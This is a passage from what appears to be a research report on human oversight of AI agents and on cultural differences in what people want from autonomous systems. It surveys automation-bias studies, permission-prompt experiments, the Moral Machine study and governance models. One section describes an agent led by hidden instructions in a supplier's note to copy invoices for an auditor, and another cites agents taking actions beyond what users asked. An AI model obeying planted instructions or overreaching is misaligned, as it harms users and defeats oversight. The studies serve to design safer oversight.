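Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, maps who shares this control. The user and any remote supervisor are closest to the machine. The designers, the manufacturer and those who train the user are further away, and regulators, government and society are furthest. For each, an organisation asks what they can influence, whether they know enough to do it well, and how they could improve the system or its use. For example, a driver learns from experience when to take over, a manufacturer can send a software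 update, and a regulator can change the conditions of use.

An engineer who limits how fast a care robot can lift may prevent more injuries than a nurse with half a second to react, which is a good reason not to leave every check to the person nearest the machine. Calvert's framework is conceptual, however, and each field must work out the details of shared control. The framework can show who is able to intervene, but not whether they would do so in time.

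### How often people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

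The effect was much smaller in a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. A hospital could reasonably use such a system because it helps more often than it harms, but this benefit doesn't show that staff will catch the system's errors.

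The studies may disagree partly because some participants cared more about the answer than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real work. The mammography experiment is a serious exception, since its participants were radiologists doing a familiar job.

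The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

People also differ in how readily they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the West Point group had about 61% lower odds of following it, adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI. The 95% interval is wide, from about 19% to 81%. The gap could come from military training or from the kind of people who choose West Point.

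*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on approving agents' actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people and don't show the same people refusing less often as they tired.

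Anthropic was promoting an automated check as a replacement for these prompts, so it benefited from showing that people did badly. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, but even if having their own files at stake had led them to catch three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed most of them. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless. But he notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence that it resists attackers.

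### Whether a better prompt helps

A reviewer can also fail because the approval request omits important information. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy every invoice into a file. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient.

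In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts for requests like this. Each of 80 volunteers used one prompt to judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
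| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it by effect may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers also spent about twice as long on the better prompts as on the short description and found them much more demanding. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most people see at work, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than usual.

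### How people supervise agents at work

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may prefer another approach rather than see danger in the plan, but they are clearly reading it. A programmer can often judge whether a plan makes sense more easily than whether one more command in a long series is safe.

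Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching the work. They approve everything automatically in more of their sessions than new users do, but they also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted (32%) to supply missing technical context or a correction.

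When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people are less involved when the work is more complex. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 69% said line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access or commands that delete data, without close review. So did 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. An agent can expose a password while producing good code, so careful code review does not replace checking the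 agent's actions.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to report approving actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for some actions, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, so it cannot show how many harmful actions they approved.

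Public code repositories provide a rough check on these answers. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on the hosting site GitHub. Someone may have read the code elsewhere.

### A workload of 600 actions a day

Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions a day and a careful review of each takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts without breaks. Suppose also that 120 of the actions spend money, send something outside the organisation, delete something or open private data, and that 30 of those 120 cannot be undone.

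| What people review | Actions | Time | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 20 hours | Errors that they approve through inattention |
| A random tenth | 60 | 2 hours | Any single error, nine times out of ten |
| Actions with serious consequences | 120 | 4 hours | Harm from the other 480, or from several steps that each look harmless |
| Actions that cannot be undone | 30 | 1 hour | Reversible errors that nobody notices |

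Sampling is good at finding a recurring fault. If six actions a day are wrong, a random tenth of the day's actions has a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and over five days the chance is about 96%. But a single disastrous payment has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, and if people review the sample afterwards, they will be too late to stop the payment even if it is included.

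How well grouping actions by consequence works depends on who writes the rules and how firm they are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

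The rule-writing group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions at the moment of action. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but total time did not reliably fall. At that rate, 600 actions would still produce about 363 prompts and 12 hours of careful review. Firm "never" rules did work, blocking 31 excessive actions with no further decision. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not fully random.

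Reviewing only irreversible actions saves the most time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its models are irreversible, which would be about five in 600, or ten minutes of review. Nearly half of all the agents' actions are in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The research leader's correspondence agent would take many more irreversible actions, because much of its job is sending email. Even a reversible action is safe only if someone notices any error in time.

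A sensible combination would be to approve the 30 irreversible actions in advance and check 60 of the others afterwards. That takes three hours and concentrates attention where finding a problem late would do the most harm. Rushing through all 600 actions at 16 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on the shortest prompt, would take one person under three hours, but those volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

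### The dispute over oversight duties

Some critics think laws requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has argued that such laws make flawed government algorithms look acceptable because a person is officially checking them. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. For example, if a care robot drops a resident, the nursing home can blame the nurse who pressed "approve".

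*Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (Alibašić, 2026) describes a "human oversight illusion", in which the law often requires human oversight in the conditions where it works worst. Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies what overseers must be able to do but not how people and machines should divide a decision, so Alibašić thinks it could become a compliance formality. Alibašić proposes standards for the human-machine system as a whole, including who decides, when a case goes to someone else, and who answers for the result.

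The experiments support the critics' claim that a nominal check can fail badly. They provide much less evidence about the consequences for institutions, because none measured whether oversight laws lead organisations to buy worse systems, or whom employers and courts blame after an accident. Alibašić's paper is conceptual and does not test its framework.

Defenders of human oversight can agree that having people approve every action is hopeless. Baum and colleagues would instead have people set an agent's limits in advance and inspect its work afterwards. They argue that the person who sets the limits owes an explanation for any harm, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. When something goes wrong, investigators should ask whether the limits were badly chosen, whether the system misrepresented or disobeyed them, or whether the inspector missed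 a warning. This is fairer to a user than automatic blame, provided developers also have to answer for the parts they control.

Anthropic also opposes laws that would require people to approve every action, and would rather ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the independent evidence supports its position on this issue. Hossain and colleagues also showed that a better prompt can cut unsafe approvals by more than half, which supports the claim that oversight can be designed and tested.

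Neither result shows that redesigned oversight is good enough for dangerous work. Volunteers with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and Yan's participants set limits in advance but then gave up much of the protection. The critics are right about blanket approval duties, but the defenders have a reasonable case for human checks on a few decisions that people have the time and knowledge to judge. An organisation could test whether its supervisors can judge a particular kind of decision by planting harmless fake errors among the real requests and counting how many they catch. A regulator could ask for that figure before relying on a human check to allow a system more autonomy.

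## How much do cultures differ in what they want from autonomous systems?

People in different societies may want autonomous systems to do different things and may want different amounts of human supervision over them. Researchers have looked for such differences with an online game about car crashes, a survey about ideal AI, a trial of care robots and interviews with experts. Only the survey measured how much control people want.

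### Whom a car should spare

The largest study concerns self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors drawings of a car whose brakes had failed. In one drawing, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

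Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these factors varied largely at random, the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. For example, a young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's.

Between June 2016 and December 2017 the site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose to take part, and most of those who gave their details were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. A huge sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for this self-selection. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population's age, sex, income and education, which barely changed the results, but they could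 not reweight for interest in driverless cars.

Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and used an algorithm to group those with similar answers. It produced three groups:

- A "Western" group contains North America and much of Europe.
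- An "Eastern" group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker, as was its preference for sparing people of high status.
- A "Southern" group includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had stronger preferences for sparing the young, people of high status, women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

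The groups differ mostly in how strong their preferences are, and much less in direction. In nearly all countries, for example, respondents preferred to spare women. The comparison also uses standardised scores, which measure how far a country is from the average country, so a country can stand out even if the gap in percentage points is small.

Responses to older moral dilemmas follow a similar pattern. These dilemmas ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, such as by diverting a runaway trolley or pushing someone into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas. People in every country ranked the dilemmas in the same order of acceptability. However, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), which reviews this work,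 notes that people in Eastern countries found the sacrifice less acceptable overall. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a separate study that found the same order in all 45 countries it covered.

### What forced choices leave out

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose a victim and could not say that a car should ignore a person's age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this restriction affected people's answers, using 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women. Of those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so.

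In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made equality look more attractive. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral wording, in which the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high for sex (92.6%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

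The reply also reports unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who set a slider to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and users chose it most often for sex, fitness and social status. For status, this contradicted their earlier choices, which had favoured the rich. They still wanted to spare the young. Each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier answers, which may have influenced their responses, though the pattern was similar among users who moved it.

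Under both methods, therefore, few people want a car to weigh sex, fitness or status when the survey lets them say so. The results differ on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment under the first wording. A German ethics commission rejected distinctions by age in 2017, so its guidelines conflict with what most Moral Machine visitors chose.

A car could treat people equally by picking a victim at random, alternating between swerving and staying on course, or always staying on course. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tested all three rules in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* and found that people mainly wanted impartiality, and that staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) cites another survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its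 lane and brake, even if that did not produce the best outcome. A car can follow that rule in an ordinary emergency without identifying anyone's age.

Bigman and Gray's evidence, which comes from two rich English-speaking countries, shows that forced choices can create an apparent preference for inequality. It doesn't establish whether Brazilians or Indonesians favor equal treatment as strongly as people in those two countries do.

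### Control and connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday uses instead of crashes. The study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one future system, such as an AI that manages a home, supports learning or detects errors in a factory. They rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected with it, then chose one characteristic from each of nine pairs. The table includes four of those choices.

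| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to behave differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Want AI to interact with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

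Cultural group accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of control, 17% in ratings of connection and 33% in the nine choices combined. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65% of the time, and the Chinese respondent would value connection more than the European American about 79% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no difference between the groups.

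The difference in control is therefore modest, and the Chinese average is still well above the middle of the scale. Many Chinese respondents wanted AI to have autonomy and also thought controlling it was important. These wishes conflict if control means approving every step, but not if it means being able to watch and stop a system. The survey had no question about which kind of control people meant.

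Ge and colleagues explain the results by how people see themselves. They suggest that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, that Chinese people more often see the two as connected and influencing each other, and that African Americans draw on both views. A separate pilot study of 373 people partly supported this explanation, because Chinese participants were more likely to want their environment to influence them.

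The samples were small and came from online panels. The Chinese group was younger and 70% male, compared with 46% for the European Americans. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. A habit of ticking higher numbers is unlikely to fully explain them, since Chinese respondents gave higher ratings for connection but lower ratings for control. But the questions were new, and the word "autonomy" may not mean quite the same thing in Chinese and English.

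### A care robot adapted to its resident's culture

If people want different things from machines, adapting a machine to them might help. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The adapted version started with information about English, Indian or Japanese culture, so it might greet an English resident with a wave and bring up football. The comparison robot had no information about the resident's background, so it might bow to the same person and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions adjusted to individual tastes in the second week.

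Residents could use the robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks. It talked, played music and videos, and helped them call relatives, but it did not move around the room or give physical care. A third group received usual care without a robot. The table shows average emotional wellbeing scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
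| Comparison robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the adapted robot and no robot was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but most of it came from the 15-point fall among residents without a robot, some of whom may have been disappointed to see others receive one. The researchers compared these two groups on 12 overlapping measures, and only this one differed significantly. If the measures had been independent, chance alone would have produced at least one such result about 46% of the time.

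Only a comparison between the two robots isolates the effect of cultural adaptation, and the differences Papadopoulos and colleagues report between them were not statistically significant. Residents also hardly noticed the adaptation. After two weeks, they rated the adapted robot's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the comparison robot's at 21.3.

Only three of the 33 residents who completed the trial were Japanese, so it can't show whether people in Japan and England respond differently. It also excluded people with severe dementia, who make up a large share of residents in many care homes. The results justify a larger trial, but they don't support a rule that care robots must adapt to culture. The trial adapted greetings and topics of conversation, so it provides no evidence about how much a robot should do without approval.

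### When the same word means different things

Surveys and laws rely on people understanding their terms in roughly the same way. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do by interviewing 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Mexico, Jamaica and France. All worked on AI or its governance and knew a particular culture well. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy from their own cultural context.

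The clearest difference was over privacy. Participants described it as something that families and communities share and negotiate, and one complained that privacy laws "only recognize the individual". For example, a rule might let a care robot send a resident's health data to a clinic if she agrees. That rule protects her individual privacy, but her family may think the information is partly theirs and expect a say.

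Many participants saw access as the first requirement of fairness. They considered a system unfair if much of the population had no smartphone or reliable electricity, even if it treated all its users alike. Transparency meant being able to question a system and trust the answer. One participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. When nobody could explain, the farmers became uncomfortable about sharing their data. A technical description of the model would probably not have helped them.

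Oguine and colleagues call these mismatches "translation gaps". Their study can't show how common each meaning is, because it included no more than three experts from any country and no members of the general public. Asking people to define a term "based on your cultural context" also invites them to describe what is distinctive about their culture. The interviews are more useful for identifying words a lawmaker should check before copying a rule from abroad.

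### Nations, incomes and stated attitudes

Most of these comparisons use nationality as a stand-in for culture, which hides differences within a country. In Ge and colleagues' survey, African Americans rated connection with AI 0.53 points higher than European Americans did, while the gap between African Americans and Chinese respondents was 0.68. In the English care homes, half of the participating residents identified primarily with Indian culture, so a robot that adapted to England as a whole would have suited them badly.

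Larger regions are even less reliable. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) used Russians as its Eastern sample, while the Moral Machine's algorithm put Russia in the Western group. Some researchers divide countries more finely. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* (2024), for example, treats English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians as separate samples, but it recruited participants through universities, and their average age was about 22.

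An apparent cultural difference may also reflect income or institutions. Moral Machine visitors from poorer countries with weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that these visitors were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. If so, their preference could change as courts and policing improve, and a government that wrote it into car software as national culture would preserve an effect of weak institutions. Similarly, the experts' concern with access to AI may reflect electricity supply more than local ideas of fairness.

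Ge and colleagues adjusted for household income, but they measured it on a different scale in each country, and they did not measure trust in companies or the state. A better test would compare people who live under the same laws and have similar incomes but different customs, such as the English and Indian residents of the same care homes.

What people tell a researcher may also differ from what they do. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their respondents would treat real AI systems as their answers suggest. Stated preferences can even depend on the role a person imagines. Most people are regularly both passengers and pedestrians, but Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that people's views of what a car should do changed strongly depending on whether they answered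 as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

Preferences about control have the same problem. In a survey, the rule-writers in Yan's experiment would have appeared to want a lot of control, but they later approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. AI companies could at least measure behaviour by comparing how often users doing similar work in different countries switch to automatic approval.

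### Which differences should affect a rule

A cultural difference matters for a rule if it would change what the rule requires and the evidence for it is reasonably strong. Most differences in views about crashes don't meet both conditions. Countries vary in how strongly people prefer to spare the young, but a car can stay in its lane and brake without detecting anyone's age. A common ban on choosing victims by sex or status would also fit what Americans and Britons say they want, though researchers should repeat Bigman and Gray's study elsewhere before anyone calls this view universal.

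The difference over control is too small to justify weaker oversight in one country than in another. All three groups that Ge and colleagues studied considered control important, so a rule requiring a working way to stop a system would suit each of them.

The differences over connection and social behaviour are large enough to affect how companies design companion robots and tutors, such as whether a robot starts conversations or displays emotion. They could also affect the law. Judging by the survey, Ning and Ding's stricter tier for machines that people form relationships with would cover much more of what Chinese users want than of what European Americans want. Since the evidence comes from one small study, a default setting that users can change is safer for now than a national requirement.

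The most important difference for lawmakers may be whose permission a system needs, because that determines who has rights over a decision. The evidence for this difference is also some of the weakest, since the accounts of shared privacy come from a few expert interviews. Before a health ministry decides whether a care robot should consult only the resident or her family too, it should ask residents and families where the robot will work, including those who disagree with the local custom.

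## How can rules fit a local culture and keep common protections?

A health ministry that has asked residents and families about a care robot still has to turn their answers into a rule. It may miss something local people value if it copies another country's rule, or leave out protections every resident needs if it starts from nothing. Lawmakers can combine common and local rules in four main ways. They can add to a shared minimum, interpret shared principles, put local values into a shared method, or leave the decision to the community the system affects.

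### Adding to a shared minimum

The EU's AI Act mostly stops member states from adding their own requirements, because different rules in every country would split the market. But Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that favour workers more than the Act does.

Many German workplaces have a works council, which employees elect to represent them. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has had a right to an outside expert, normally at the employer's expense. A German nursing home that brings in an AI-controlled lifting robot may therefore have to pay for someone to explain it to the staff's representatives. The rule relies on an institution that many other countries lack, so it works as a German addition but would make little sense as an EU-wide duty.

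A shared minimum works when people agree on what counts as more protection. A lower limit on a care robot's force clearly protects a resident more than a higher one. It is less clear whether she is better protected by a rule that her daughter must also approve each change to her care. The rule may catch a bad decision, but it also gives the resident less say. A country that adopted it could describe it as added protection even if the resident experienced it as a loss.

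### Interpreting shared principles

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the states of the Council of Europe, has the most developed version of this approach. It gives each state a "margin of appreciation", some room to judge how a right applies in its own society. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), British authorities had seized a schoolbook that had a chapter on sex and circulated freely in several other European countries. The court found no uniform European conception of morals and accepted the seizure, but said it would keep supervising such decisions.

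A state's margin for setting its own rules narrows when the right matters a great deal to the person affected, or when most states already agree. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The judges found that almost no other member state allowed indefinite storage, and ruled against Britain. They added that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. A government that let care robots record residents around the clock could face the same argument.

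The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, also sets out seven shared principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity. It advises organisations to choose the degree of human involvement according to how likely and severe the harm would be. Reuters reported in 2023 that a draft asked companies to consider cultural differences between countries.

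The guide is voluntary, and no court or regional body reviews how a country or company interprets it. A hospital in one member state could decide that fairness requires equal error rates for all ethnic groups, while a hospital in another could decide that it only requires using the same software for everyone. Both could say they follow the guide. The European system also allows differences, but people who think their government has gone too far can challenge it before judges from other countries.

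### Putting local values into a shared method

With a shared method, every country does the same calculation or answers the same questions, but uses its own values. The distance a self-driving car keeps from the car in front is a good example because the effect of each value is easy to calculate.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a formula for this distance. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into something a car could compute. A human driver does not prepare for everything that is physically possible, since that would make driving impossible, but for a reasonable worst case. For two cars going the same way, the smallest safe gap is

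*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- *v* and *u*, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- *ρ*, the time the rear car takes to respond
- *a*, the most it might accelerate during that time
- *b*, the least it will brake afterwards
- *B*, the hardest the front car will brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third gives the distance it then needs to stop, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

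Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s² before it responds. The gap then depends on the two assumptions about braking. These illustrative values do not come from the paper.

| Hardest braking by the front car (*B*) | Least braking by the rear car (*b*) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 31.6 m |
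| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 28.2 m |

Raising the rear car's minimum braking from 4 to 5 m/s² cuts the gap by more than 11 metres. The shorter gap is safe only if the car can brake that hard on the local roads, so this value should depend on tyres and road surfaces rather than on what people prefer.

The assumption about how hard the front car can brake leaves more room for local judgement, because it depends partly on how people drive and how much caution they will accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that assuming harder braking covers more emergencies but makes the rear car drive more timidly. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car must leave enough room to stop as if the front car were already stationary, which is 68 metres in this example. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep cutting into a gap that long.

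A lower value also carries a risk. If a car keeps a 28-metre gap because it expects the driver ahead to brake at no more than 5 m/s², but that driver brakes at 8 m/s², the gap would be 15 metres too short in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, which determine what every driver may assume about the others.

#### How IEEE 2846 leaves the values open

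IEEE standard 2846-2022, published in April 2022, takes a similar approach. For a set of common situations, such as following a car or passing a pedestrian, it lists what developers must make assumptions about. The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. In slides on the final draft, IEEE (2022) shows the limits on this behaviour as symbols without numbers. For example, when one car follows another, the front car's braking must stay below some maximum, and the user of the standard must set that maximum. The slides also list support for "regional differences in behavior" among the features of a good safety model.

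Jack Weast, who chaired the working group, told Fierce Electronics that the standard gives governments a "minimum bar and baseline" for rules suited to their localities (*New safety standard governs self-driving cars*). The standard sets a minimum list of things to consider, but does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Two countries could both follow it while one requires a gap of 28 metres and the other 48 metres.

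*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. If the regulator sets no value, the manufacturer has to choose one, and it has commercial reasons to want a car that doesn't hold up traffic.

According to IEEE, only two regulations contained such assumptions in early 2022. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN's lane-keeping regulation treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. That figure describes the automated car's own braking, so a regulator should not copy it into the formula as a limit on how hard the car in front brakes.

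IEEE (2025) has since published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, with guidance on finding suitable values. Local traffic is one source. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and took the most extreme behaviour they found as the limit. In 328 cases where a car followed another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2 m/s².

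That figure comes from three calm hours on a campus with a speed limit of 50 km/h. A regulator who treated it as the hardest braking to expect would be assuming that nobody makes an emergency stop. Local data can describe local habits, but a short recording will miss rare fatal events. The regulator would need far longer records, or tests of how hard local vehicles can brake.

Rules could set a common limit on collision risk and let each country choose its own braking assumptions, as long as it showed that cars using them stayed within that limit. The assumptions would vary with local roads and driving habits, but the maximum risk to a passenger would be the same everywhere.

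#### UNESCO's questions for governments

UNESCO applies a shared method to whole countries. Its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, and its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) helps governments assess how prepared they are to follow it. A national team answers questions about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. The team consults people outside government, and the report recommends next steps for the country. Chile was among the first to complete the assessment and updated its national AI policy afterwards.

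The assessment uses the same questions everywhere, so readers can compare countries with different priorities. A country with unreliable electricity may put access first, while one with widespread facial recognition may start with privacy. But the assessment has no pass mark, so a government can answer every question honestly and still leave people with little protection.

### Letting the affected community decide

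Some Indigenous peoples reject the idea that a national government should interpret their values for them. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, after outsiders had long collected data about them without their control. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the related CARE principles in 2019, which call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

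Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, exercises this kind of control. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days by asking Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and it used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. It kept control of them and wrote a licence that lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori. A company that wanted the recordings for a Māori-speaking care robot would have to agree terms with Te Hiku.

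Te Hiku could set terms because it held something that companies wanted and had an organisation able to say no. Nursing home residents usually have neither. They could elect a council with the power to refuse a robot or limit what it records, but the council would need independent advice, and someone would have to make sure that residents with dementia were represented. Community control also doesn't replace safety testing, because a council can't tell from a demonstration whether a robot's arm will fail after 10,000 lifts.

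### How governments justify their approaches

National governments are the most likely to choose among these methods. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) finds that governments broadly share values such as transparency, fairness and accountability but put them into practice very differently. The table covers general AI policy in five countries and the EU.

| | Official justification | Main form |
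|---|---|---|
| EU | Protecting health, safety and fundamental rights within a single market | One binding law with tiers |
| UK | Supporting innovation by fitting rules to each sector | Principles from a 2023 white paper, applied by existing regulators |
| China | Balancing development with security and social stability | Binding rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI |
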